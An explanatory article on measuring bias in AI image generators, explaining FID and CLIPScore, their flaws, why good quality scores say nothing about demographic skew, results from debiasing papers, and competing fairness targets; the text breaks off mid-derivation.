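# Measuring bias in AI image generators: why image-quality metrics do not carry over to fairness, and what regulators would need instead

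## Image generators and the two scores used to judge them

An image generator is a model, or a product built on one, that makes pictures from a text description (the prompt). Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) report in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* that Midjourney alone had over 16 million active users in July 2023. Researchers who compare generators mostly ask whether the pictures look real and whether they match the prompt, and there is a widely used score for each. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better.

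A public body choosing between two image generators for its leaflets can give both the same captions and, once the images exist, rank the generators on quality within an hour. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. Generating the images takes longer: Lee and colleagues measured two seconds per image for Stable Diffusion, so 30,000 images would take one machine about 17 hours.

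The public body may also ask which of the two generators is less biased. Bias here means a measured difference in how the images depict groups of people, or in how well the generator serves them, whether or not the difference is acceptable. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) reviewed twenty studies of gender bias in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* and found no standard approach, in contrast to the well-established metrics for quality. The studies also disagree about the same product. Bakr and colleagues found only slight gender bias in OpenAI's DALL-E 2, while Lee and colleagues placed it among the most gender-biased of 26 generators. In Lee and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, DALL-E 2 was less biased than the other generator only one time in ten on gender, but about three times in four on skin tone.

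### From prompt to picture

Developers train a generator on a very large collection of captioned images. Of the 26 generators Lee and colleagues compared, 21 were diffusion models. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the forward and reverse processes these models use. In the forward process, the training software mixes random noise into a real image, a little more at each step, until only noise remains. The network learns to reverse a single step by predicting the slightly cleaner image from the noisier one. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the trained network repeatedly until an image is left.

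A text encoder, which is a second network, turns the prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding) that guides the removal of noise at every step. The initial noise comes from a random number generator, which starts from a value called the seed. Repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings normally produces the same picture, and changing the seed produces a new one.

A prompt corresponds to a distribution of pictures, and each request draws one from it. "A photo of a software developer" leaves gender, age and skin tone open, but the picture has to show a particular person, so the model fills in these details from patterns in its training data. Shi and colleagues note that the model can also amplify a skew already in the data. One picture of a male developer is therefore little evidence of a skew, though 97 men in 100 pictures would be some. Quality also has to be judged over a set of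 pictures, because a single superb image could be luck, or the same image the generator produces every time.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, which proposed a better way to train generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. They needed a metric to show the improvement, and the usual one, the Inception Score, did not compare generated images with real ones.

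The calculation starts with two piles of images, a reference set of real ones and a set from the generator. Software runs every image through Inception-v3, a network that Google researchers had trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of a large collection called ImageNet. It stops just before the end. At that point, as *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) lays out, the network has reduced the image to 2,048 numbers, its features, but has not yet chosen a class. For each pile the software then computes the average of every feature (the mean) and a table of how much each feature varies and how it moves together with every other one (the covariance). It treats each pile as if its features followed a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, and takes the Fréchet distance between the two bell curves:

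$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those of the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The formula is much friendlier with one feature in place of 2,048. The covariance is then just the square of the standard deviation $s$, the second term becomes $s^2 + s_w^2 - 2ss_w$, and the whole thing reduces to

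$$(m - m_w)^2 + (s - s_w)^2$$

If the real images average 5 on the feature with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A generator can score worse because its average is off or because its images vary too much or too little. If it produced the same perfect picture every time, its standard deviation would be zero, which would add 4 to the distance. Because the differences are squared, too much variety raises the distance as much as too little, and readers cannot tell from the total which occurred.

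Heusel and colleagues say they used only means and covariances for practical reasons. Fully describing a distribution requires an infinite series of such statistics. They kept the first two and used a Gaussian because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond them.

Heusel and colleagues tested both scores on damaged images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They used six kinds of damage: noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, scattered black and white pixels, and a growing share of unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in every case, while the Inception Score wavered, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way. They called FID's behaviour consistent with human judgement. This is true in a modest sense, since anyone can see that a blurred face is worse than a sharp one, but telling two good generators apart is harder.

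### CLIPScore

FID doesn't take the prompt into account, so a generator that answered every request for a cat with a realistic photograph of a bus could still score well if the reference set had enough buses. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

It too began elsewhere. Hessel and colleagues wanted to grade programs that write captions for photographs, without paying people to write model captions for comparison. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained on 400 million images with captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, the other does the same for a text, and training pushed the two lists together for true pairs and apart for mismatched ones. The closeness of the lists is their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The score is

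$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

with $c$ for the text and $v$ for the image. The 2.5 is cosmetic. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and rarely one much above 0.4, so the factor stretches the results over a range from 0 to 1, and a cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. Descriptions often drop both the factor and the floor, as *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) does, and this makes no practical difference to a ranking. For a set of images, the evaluator averages over all pairs.

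There was good evidence that CLIPScore worked for judging captions. On one collection of 17,000 expert ratings, it had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human grades, against 0.45 for SPICE, the best of the older metrics in common use. Hessel and colleagues also gathered 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, and so could not have been in CLIP's training data, and had two programs caption each one. The caption that most human judges preferred got the higher CLIPScore in 86 per cent of cases, while the judges agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time. CLIPScore did worse on captions that went beyond plain description. People found captions with some personality more engaging than literal ones 65 per cent of the time, but the literal caption got the higher CLIPScore 80 per cent of the time.

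CLIPScore was designed to judge how well a caption fits a given image, but evaluators of image generators use the same formula to judge how well an image fits a given text. The evidence from captions applies only partly to this new use. The score is also no longer quite independent of what it measures, because Stable Diffusion, as Wu and colleagues note, reads its prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

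### What made them standard

Neither formula is especially deep, and there were alternatives. Four things around the formulas seem to have mattered more.

Evaluators test image generators with shared sets of photographs and prompts. According to *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024), the usual reference set for FID on text-to-image models is COCO 30K, about 30,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. The generators get those captions as prompts. For prompts without photographs, evaluators can use public lists such as PartiPrompts, which has 1,633 prompts.

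Both scores are automatic and need no human raters. They rely on fixed models, Inception-v3 and CLIP, that anyone can download. Two laboratories that score the same images with the same code get the same numbers.

People who use these scores agree that a lower FID and a higher CLIPScore are better, so a developer who reports either one does not have to defend that preference.

Finally, the scores partly agree with human ratings. Lee and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate the output of their 26 generators and found a correlation of 0.59 between FID and rated photorealism, and of 0.42 between CLIPScore and rated match with the prompt. They reasonably call this agreement weak, but it is strong enough for a very bad generator to get a very bad score.

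This makes a score comparable from one paper to the next, though not necessarily correct, and FID has remained in wide use. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on speeding up diffusion models, calls FID ubiquitous. *M3-Score* (2026) describes it as the most frequently reported metric in medical image synthesis, and *CADMA* (November 2026) as the dominant benchmark in image generation. All three were written when the criticisms of FID were already well known.

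### The scores are in dispute too

Those criticisms are serious enough that one could object to the whole contrast between measuring quality and measuring bias. If the quality scores are unsound, perhaps quality measurement has no real advantage over bias measurement.

FID is unreliable on small samples because it requires estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared real images with other real images, which should give an FID of zero. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images on each side and 1.99 with 25,000. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) likewise found that FID clearly separated generated from real ImageNet pictures only above about 2,000 samples, while two other distances needed fewer. Jayasumana and colleagues, citing earlier work by Chong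 and Forsyth, say that the error differs between generators, enough for their ranking to change with the sample size.

The Gaussian assumption is false. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard statistical tests on the Inception features of COCO 30K, and all three rejected the assumption with near certainty. They also built a two-dimensional example of what can go wrong. They split a round cloud of points into four clumps and moved the clumps further and further apart, keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The clumps eventually looked nothing like the original cloud, but the Fréchet distance computed under the Gaussian assumption stayed at zero throughout.

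Starting from noise, Chen used an optimiser to adjust 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet. The images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs that Chen had held back. Ordinary generators don't produce images like these, which have to be searched for deliberately. But developers do use FID to guide training, as Heusel and colleagues did in 2017 to decide when to stop, and a score that people optimise needs to be more robust than one they only check at the end.

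The features come from Inception-v3, which learned from roughly a million photographs, each with one prominent object from a list of 1,000 classes. People ask image generators for a much wider range of pictures. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) mapped which parts of a picture influenced the distance most. For a collection of portraits, those parts were typically not on the person's face.

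The same researchers ran what was then the largest human study of the subject, with more than 1,000 paid participants and 207,000 responses. Participants saw one image at a time, either real or from one of 41 generators, and judged whether it was real. A generator scored higher the more often people mistook its images for real ones. On all but the simplest of the four image collections, no common metric computed on Inception features correlated strongly with these scores. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the collections and tied with GANs on the fourth, yet GANs often had the better FID.

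Jayasumana and colleagues found a starker conflict between FID and human raters. They compared a text-to-image model, Muse, with a version they had cut short to make its pictures worse. Raters looked at pairs of images for all 1,633 PartiPrompts. They preferred the full model 92.5 per cent of the time and the truncated one 6.9 per cent, but the truncated one had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40. The test covered only one pair of models, and the researchers were promoting a replacement metric, but neither fact easily explains such a large disagreement.

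Critics of FID propose different fixes. Jayasumana and colleagues replace both the features and the distance. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP features and maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Stein and colleagues keep the Fréchet distance and replace only the network, using DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels. They report that this mostly removes the conflict with human judgement. The Muse test gives some support to their view that the features are the main problem. In that test, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which drops the Gaussian assumption but keeps the Inception features, also gave the worse model the better score.

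*TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of metric matters. It scored twelve ImageNet generators, which take a class label instead of a prompt, under six metrics. One of them, RAR-XXL, had an FID of 1.482, while two sets of real photographs scored 1.491 against each other. By FID, the generator's images were therefore marginally closer to real photographs than a second set of real photographs was, but RAR-XXL did much worse on other metrics.

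| Metric | What it compares | Best of the twelve | Place of RAR-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception features | RAR-XXL | 1 |
| KID | Inception features | StyleGAN-XL | 6 |
| CMMD | CLIP features | PixelMeanFlow | 11 |
| Gram-MMD | texture statistics from DINOv2 | SiT-XL/2 (SDE) | 12 |
| Gram-MMD | texture statistics from DC-AE | StyleGAN-XL | 12 |
| TRIG | features trained on textures | VAR-d30 | 9 |

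The six metrics put five different generators in first place. Some of the gaps are small, and RAR-XXL's exact rank under KID is within the noise, but first and last place are far apart. TRIG is Xu and colleagues' own metric, which they argue agrees better with human ratings of realness. The best and worst FID scores differ by 5.4 points, less than a quarter of what Chen gained on other images by changing only the sample size.

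Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 still routinely report FID, but not all of them trust it, so they report other scores alongside it. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* gives FID, CMMD, a CLIP score and ImageReward. ImageReward is a learned preference model, a network trained to predict people's judgements of generated images. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* reports that it matches human rankings better than FID or CLIPScore. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) lists two more learned preference models, PickScore and HPSv2, along with GenEval, which checks whether the objects in the prompt appear in the image. Public arenas use direct human votes instead of a fixed automatic score. Visitors to these websites see two images from unnamed generators and vote for one, and the operators use the votes to rank the generators.

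### A quarrel about the instrument, or about the goal

People who disagree about how to measure image quality want the same thing from the images. Disputes about bias are also about what the goal should be, for instance whether pictures of engineers should show as many women as men or match the proportion of women in the actual workforce.

The critical papers treat human judgement as the standard for image quality. Stein and colleagues take people's ability to tell real images from fake as the ground truth. Jayasumana and colleagues call human raters the gold standard, and Xu and colleagues defend their metric by the same test. The Muse result can refute FID only if raters' choices show which pictures are better, and it would be odd to reply that 92.5 per cent of those choices rested on a wrong idea of a good picture.

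People want different things from images, and a single "quality" score hides these differences. In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, Openjourney, a generator tuned on artistic images, beat its rivals 84 per cent of the time on aesthetics but 8 per cent of the time on likeness to real photographs. Stein and colleagues deliberately left variety out of their human test because realism was the property people could judge. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* evaluates images by how well they train object-detection software, not by how pleasing they look.

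A buyer can usually settle which image-quality metric to use by naming what the images are for. An art director and an engineer who needs training data will choose different metrics, and neither has to think the other is wrong. Naming the use seems to help less with bias. Two people can agree that the pictures are for a careers leaflet, and agree on who appears in each one, but still want different proportions of each group.

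The choice of goal explains only part of the trouble with bias measurement. Two teams, for example, reached different verdicts on DALL-E 2. According to Wu and colleagues, Bakr's team had a language model write its prompts, assigned gender with face-analysis software and computed a mean absolute deviation. Lee and colleagues filled templates with adjectives and professions, assigned gender with CLIP and used a different distance. Both teams took an even split between men and women as the ideal, so a disagreement about what a fair set of pictures would look like cannot explain why their results differed.

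## Why a good quality score says nothing about fairness

If a public body ranks two generators by FID and CLIPScore, the winner is not necessarily the less biased one, for three reasons. FID compares generated images with a reference set, so any skew in that set becomes part of the target. CLIPScore scores each image separately and averages the results, so it doesn't measure the gender ratio across the images. The networks behind the scores have also learned associations between groups and roles, which can tilt a score towards stereotyped pictures.

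### The reference set's skew becomes the target

Suppose an image feature averages −1 in pictures of men and +1 in pictures of women, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. If a share $p$ of the pictures shows men, the feature has a mean of $1 - 2p$ and a variance of $0.25 + 4p(1-p)$, where the second term is the variance between the groups. A reference set with 80 per cent men then has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.94. With one feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

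| Generator | Share of men | Distance from a reference set with 80% men | Distance from a reference set with 50% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the skew | 80% | 0 | 0.39 |
| Draws only men | 100% | 0.36 | 1.38 |
| Balanced | 50% | 0.39 | 0 |
| Draws only women | 0% | 2.76 | 1.38 |

The generator that copies the skew scores a perfect 0 against the skewed set. The all-male generator scores 0.36, and the balanced one scores 0.39, the worst of the three. Nearly all of the balanced generator's penalty comes from its mean, which is 0.6 from the reference mean. The all-male generator's mean is only 0.4 from the reference, and its lack of variety adds slightly more to its score than its mean does. Only a generator that draws mostly women scores worse than the balanced one.

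Real FID adds up differences over 2,048 features, and gender may have little weight among them. If the example had a second feature for sharpness, and the generator that copies the skew fell 0.7 short of the real photographs on it, that generator would score 0.49, worse than a sharp, balanced generator at 0.39. So the more skewed generator does not always get the better FID. But a reader who sees 0.49 and 0.39 cannot tell whether sharpness or the share of women made the difference.

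The effect could be weaker in practice for two reasons. Many COCO captions already specify "a man" or "a woman", so the share of women depends less on the generator. Inception-v3 may also respond weakly to gender, since Stein and colleagues found that the influential parts of a portrait were typically not on the face. But if FID hardly responds to the share of women, a buyer can't use it to judge that share either. CMMD replaces the features but still compares images with a reference set, so the problem remains.

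### An average over single pictures

Suppose a generator makes a hundred good images from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and good images of male and female doctors both have a CLIPScore of 0.75. The average score will be 0.75 whether the images show a hundred men or fifty men and fifty women.

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) prove a more general version in *Bias Begets Bias*. They assume that pictures of every group match the prompt equally well, and that the scoring function's average error for each group is at most α. A generator's expected score is the average of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of its output. Every group score lies within α of the same true value, so the generator's expected score does too. The expected scores of two generators can therefore differ by at most 2α, however differently they mix the groups.

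Kuchlous and colleagues rightly present this as desirable, since a picture of a female doctor should not score lower because the doctor is a woman. But improving CLIPScore as a quality metric also makes it less informative about who appears in the images. If α were zero, a generator that produced only men would get the same score as one that produced both men and women.

### What the scoring networks have learned

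For CLIP, α isn't zero. Kuchlous and colleagues collected pictures of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored all of them against both job titles. For "doctor", the men averaged 0.800 and the women 0.780. For "nurse", the men averaged 0.772 and the women 0.833. Both prompts used the same pictures, so better photographs of one gender cannot explain the reversal. Kuchlous and colleagues report that a generator that draws only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5 per cent higher than a balanced one, but their averages give about 2.5 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is the lead over a generator with the roles reversed. The test covers only two occupations.

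Larger tests gave similar results, though the gaps are often small. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) compared CLIP's cosine similarity scores for images of men and women in 100 occupations and found an average gap of 0.0111. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) tested how accurately metrics distinguished good captions from bad ones. CLIPScore's accuracy differed significantly between pictures of men and of women for more than half of the concepts tested, while older metrics that count shared words showed no such difference. In *DebFilter* (2026), which presents a method for reducing bias, pictures of men tended to match a neutral job title best. Pictures that the method had changed to show women scored higher when the prompt included "female", as in "a female sheriff".

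The same association can affect both the pictures and their scores, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. *LightFair* (2025), another debiasing paper, measured how much closer CLIP placed each of 80 job titles to pictures of one gender than to pictures of the other. Job titles with a larger difference had a stronger gender skew in Stable Diffusion's output. Kuchlous and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by training a small diffusion model on equal numbers of men and women, but with word embeddings that put "nurse" nearer to "woman" and "philosopher" nearer to "man". Women made up 59.6 per cent of the nurses it generated and 44.6 per cent of the philosophers. With only 109 usable pictures of nurses and 130 of philosophers, the nurse result is of borderline statistical significance and the philosopher result could easily be chance.

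Learned preference models show much larger effects. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited six scoring models, including CLIP, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS. They searched for starting noise that would produce a person of a chosen race and gender from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, leaving the prompt unchanged. Optimising for HPS turned 89.2 per cent of the pictures of people who were not White into pictures of White people, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. The vast majority of pictures of White people still showed White people after optimisation.

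In a related test with prompts that did specify race and gender, optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

These figures have two limitations. Software assigned the race labels, using CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who had stated their own race. Optimizing pictures for the highest possible score is also a harsher test than scoring finished pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore also scored matched pictures that differed mainly in race or gender. For job titles, men's faces tended to score higher in occupations that mostly employ men in the United States, and women's faces in those that mostly employ women. The exceptions favored men, whose faces scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations. The effect was weaker in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because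 the face then mattered less. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest", so flattering descriptions alone do not explain the ranking.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) also tested CLIP alongside three preference models built from it. Comparing them can separate what human ratings added from what CLIP already contained.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor rates how attractive an image is, and Lee and colleagues used it as one of their automatic measures. Its makers also used it to select about 1.2 billion images for a training collection. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found that images in that collection whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to pass a stricter threshold of 6.5, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Among roughly 625,000 images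 above the threshold, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" and none contained "non-binary".

Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 13,054 images from its Islamic department or the 30,011 from its Greek and Roman department scored 6.5 or higher, while 35 of 2,289 European paintings did. Part of the difference may arise because the predictor scores flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects. On WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, it scored 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès above the threshold, but only one of 762 by Picasso. The predictor's training ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

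Returning to human judges doesn't remove the problem. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a study in which 47 people ranked sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Even between the real photographs, which differed little in realism, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. This happened even when the instructions asked about fidelity and quality, although the effect was larger when they asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

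Mannering and colleagues used these choices to simulate a public arena. Attractive generated faces scored about 124 Elo points higher than less attractive real ones, enough to win about two contests in three. They also edited 100 face photographs along 40 attributes and scored the results with five preference models. In four of the five, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68. For PickScore, youth came second at 0.56. A generator may therefore rank first in an arena partly because it draws younger and more attractive people.

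The direction of the bias depends on which score is used. CLIP favored men as doctors and women as nurses, while the aesthetic predictor let through more images with captions about women. An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

### Repairing the scores

Someone who accepts all this could still propose fixing the scores instead of abandoning them. They could balance a skewed reference set, and compute the score separately for each group if an average hides differences between them.

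A balanced reference set fixes the first example. In the last column of the table above, the balanced generator scores 0 and the all-male one scores 1.38. But suppose a generator draws equal numbers of doctors and nurses, and makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman. Half of its people are women, so it also scores 0 on the gender feature alone.

FID can detect the pattern if a second feature separates doctors from nurses in the same way and the reference set contains both jobs, with equal numbers of men and women in each. The distance between the two sets then rises to 0.53, because FID also compares how features vary together. A balanced set of plain portraits would not be enough. Someone also has to decide what share of the doctors in the reference set should be women, and FID only measures the distance from a set built on that choice. Blur and odd lighting still add to that distance.

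Kuchlous and colleagues propose fixing CLIPScore by comparing each picture with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score. In their test, this score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed, so it grades prompt matching more fairly but is even worse than the original at detecting an all-male set.

Computing scores by group is more promising, because unequal quality is a real harm. A generator that draws convincing men and distorted women serves some of its users badly, even if it draws both equally often. Lee and colleagues included a test of this kind in their benchmark, HEIM, which covers 12 aspects and measures "bias" and "fairness" separately. Its bias measures are based on the gender and skin tone of the people in the pictures. Its fairness test changes the gender terms in ordinary COCO captions or rewrites the captions in African American dialect,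 then measures how much worse the pictures match the prompts. Human ratings fell for about half of the generators. Openjourney lost 0.25 points on a five-point scale when the captions were in dialect.

Across the 26 generators in HEIM, the published win rates for quality have almost no correlation with those for low gender bias (−0.13) or low skin-tone bias (−0.04). In some extreme cases, a model did well on one and badly on the other. DALL-E 2, which did badly on gender bias, won every head-to-head comparison on quality and 97 per cent of those on prompt matching. minDALL-E, a small open model, won all its comparisons on gender bias, but only 32 per cent on quality and 15 per cent on prompt matching.

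Prompt matching, by contrast, has a correlation of about −0.46 with low gender bias, so the generators that followed prompts better tended to show more gender bias. Part of this may be an artefact, because CLIP assigned the gender labels, and if a weak generator's people are hard to make out, the labels may split almost evenly by accident. Either way, a buyer could not use a good prompt-matching score as a sign of low bias.

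*LightFair* measures unequal quality for neutral prompts. For each job title, it sorts the pictures by apparent gender or race, computes each group's average CLIP score, and takes the difference as the quality gap. It also reports a share gap, the difference in how often the groups appear. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender quality gap was 1.90, against an overall average CLIP score of about 29. The two gaps can move in opposite directions. One earlier method, which fine-tunes the generator, reduced the share gap but widened the quality gap to 2.31.

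A strongly skewed generator may produce only seven or eight women in a hundred pictures, which makes their average quality score unreliable, and if it produces none, there is no quality gap to compute. This measure also relies on CLIP to grade the pictures. The 0.0111 gap that *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* found would be about 1.1 on what appears to be *LightFair*'s scale, and *LightFair* reports a remaining gender gap of 0.99 after debiasing. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different pictures and possibly different versions of CLIP, but some of the remaining gap may come from CLIP rather than from the pictures.

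An evaluator can split FID by world region in the same way, by prompting the generator for houses in each region and comparing the results with photographs taken there. Each region needs the same number of images, because sample size alone moved FID by more than 20 points in Chen's test on real photographs. A region with fewer images could score that much worse even if their quality was the same. With equal samples, the test could show that a generator draws houses in Lagos less faithfully than houses in Paris.

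A good quality score does not show which country's houses a generator draws when the prompt says only "a house". Similarly, a generator could draw male and female surgeons equally well when the prompt specifies the gender, but draw only men when it doesn't. Its quality scores for men and women would be equal, even though a careers leaflet made from neutral prompts would show only male surgeons.

### What happens when researchers rebalance the output

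Papers on debiasing offer a direct check, because they change who appears in the pictures and then report the quality scores again. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) reports the figures below on gender in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of people at work. TES is the paper's own debiasing method. A share gap of 0 means equal numbers of men and women, and 1 means only one gender appears.

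| Method | Share gap | Quality gap | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.85 | 1.84 | 29.90 | 259.36 |
| UCE | 0.90 | 1.67 | 29.41 | 268.52 |
| debias VL | 0.43 | 1.44 | 28.20 | 245.11 |
| EntiGen | 0.42 | 2.10 | 29.25 | 255.01 |
| LightFair | 0.33 | 1.40 | 30.82 | 231.46 |
| TES | 0.26 | 1.40 | 30.08 | 226.13 |

FID improved for every method that reduced the share gap and got worse for the one that increased it. This may be due to the choice of reference set rather than evidence that FID measures fairness. *LightFair* computed FID against FairFace, a collection of face photographs that its makers balanced by race. Kim and colleagues give the same figures as *LightFair* for that method and for the unmodified model, so they presumably used the same reference set. If the reference set is more balanced than the generator's output, rebalancing moves the output towards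 it, as in the other column of the table for the 80/20 example. The CLIP score showed no such pattern, rising for two of the four methods that narrowed the share gap and falling for the other two.

Results were less orderly with a different set of methods and a different reference set. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) compared debiasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits, as the reference set. The unmodified model had a gender discrepancy of 0.564 from an even split and an FID of 120.06 (lower is better). A fine-tuning method reduced the discrepancy to 0.050 but raised the FID to 161.47. Shi and colleagues' DiffLens reduced the discrepancy to 0.046 and lowered the FID to 112.83. The two methods' FIDs were therefore almost 49 points apart despite nearly identical gender mixes, while their CLIP scores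 differed by only 0.0005. In this case, FID mostly reflected other changes the methods had made to the pictures.

All of these FID values rest on small samples. Zaleska and colleagues used 2,000 generated images, and Kim and colleagues generated 600 per run, fewer than the number of features in the calculation. The values are only comparable within a single setup. Some papers leave FID out. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) evaluated their method *FairImagen* with CLIPScore, which measures prompt matching, and MUSIQ, a network that rates the visual quality of single images. They reported that the mix became more even but that prompt matching and quality both fell moderately.

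Kim and colleagues also tested a simplified version of TES that adjusts the prompt's embedding only once, at the start. Compared with the unmodified model in the same test, its FID improved from 246.61 to 236.38 and its CLIP score from 29.86 to 30.17, so a buyer who saw only these two scores would have chosen it over the original. Yet the share gap barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81, and the quality gap between men and women grew from 1.06 to 5.76. The 5.76 is probably noisy because the pictures included so few women, but it is far above the quality gap of any method in the table.

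## What it could mean for a set of images to be fair

FID and CLIPScore don't measure who appears in the images, so an evaluator who wants to know has to count. Suppose a generator is given the prompt "a photo of a chief executive" and produces 97 images of men and 3 of women. Whether that is unfair depends on what the images should have shown, which counting can't determine.

### Bias, fairness and harm

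In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2022 to 2025 and found that researchers sometimes confuse "bias" with "fairness". Smith and colleagues use "fairness" only for a comparison with a stated ideal. By their definition, 97 men in 100 pictures is a bias, but it can be called unfair only after someone has specified what the number should be and how far a generator may deviate from it.

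In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several ways generated images can harm people, including degrading depictions, worse service for some users, and knock-on effects on people's opportunities. They point out that the same bias can matter more or less depending on how the model is used. A skew towards male faces is a smaller problem in a classroom illustration than in a picture that police use to look for a suspect.

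Images can be biased without being harmful, and the reverse is also true. A generator that depicts medieval popes only as men has a total gender skew, but this harms nobody. One that sexualises men and women equally may harm both, even though it has no gender skew.

Smith and colleagues sort the biases reported in the literature into six kinds. In the table below, the example about doctors comes from AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, who studied SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The example about administrative assistants comes from Naik and Nushi (2023), *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*. The other examples come from studies that Smith and colleagues cite.

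| Kind of bias | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | How often each group appears for a neutral prompt | Women were 4.85% of 10,000 pictures of doctors |
| Stereotyping | Which roles, traits or settings accompany a group unasked | "A person stealing" produced people with dark skin |
| Amplification | A group's share of the output, compared with its share of the training data | Women were about 10% of generated engineers but 25% of those in the training data |
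| Composition | Who does what in a scene with several people | "Boy feeding woman" came out as a woman feeding a boy |
| Unequal fidelity | How accurately the generator draws each group on request | 60% of pictures for "a male administrative assistant" showed women |
| Unequal refusal | Whose pictures the safety filters block | "A person with bipolar disorder, photo" led to a content-policy warning |

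An image generator doesn't always amplify the imbalances in its training data. AlDahoul and colleagues compared 10,000 SDXL pictures of "a person" with 88,714 faces from the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Men and women were equally common in the training sample, but 65 per cent of the generated people were men. White people made up 63 per cent of the training sample and 47 per cent of the generated people. The comparison is loose, because the training faces had varied captions while the generated ones all came from a single prompt.

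### Three fairness targets

According to Smith and colleagues, researchers who do state an ideal choose from three kinds. The first is equal shares, such as half men and half women, regardless of the real-world shares. The second is shares that match the real world, usually based on workforce or census figures. The third is equal performance, meaning the generator draws every group equally well and follows prompts about each equally closely.

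The first two conflict whenever the real shares are unequal. Let $r$ be women's share of an occupation and $p$ their share of the generated pictures. Equal shares requires $p = 1/2$ and matching the real world requires $p = r$, so both can hold only if $r = 1/2$. A compromise doesn't escape the problem, because the two errors always add up to at least the distance between the targets:

$$|p - \tfrac{1}{2}| + |p - r| \geq |r - \tfrac{1}{2}|$$

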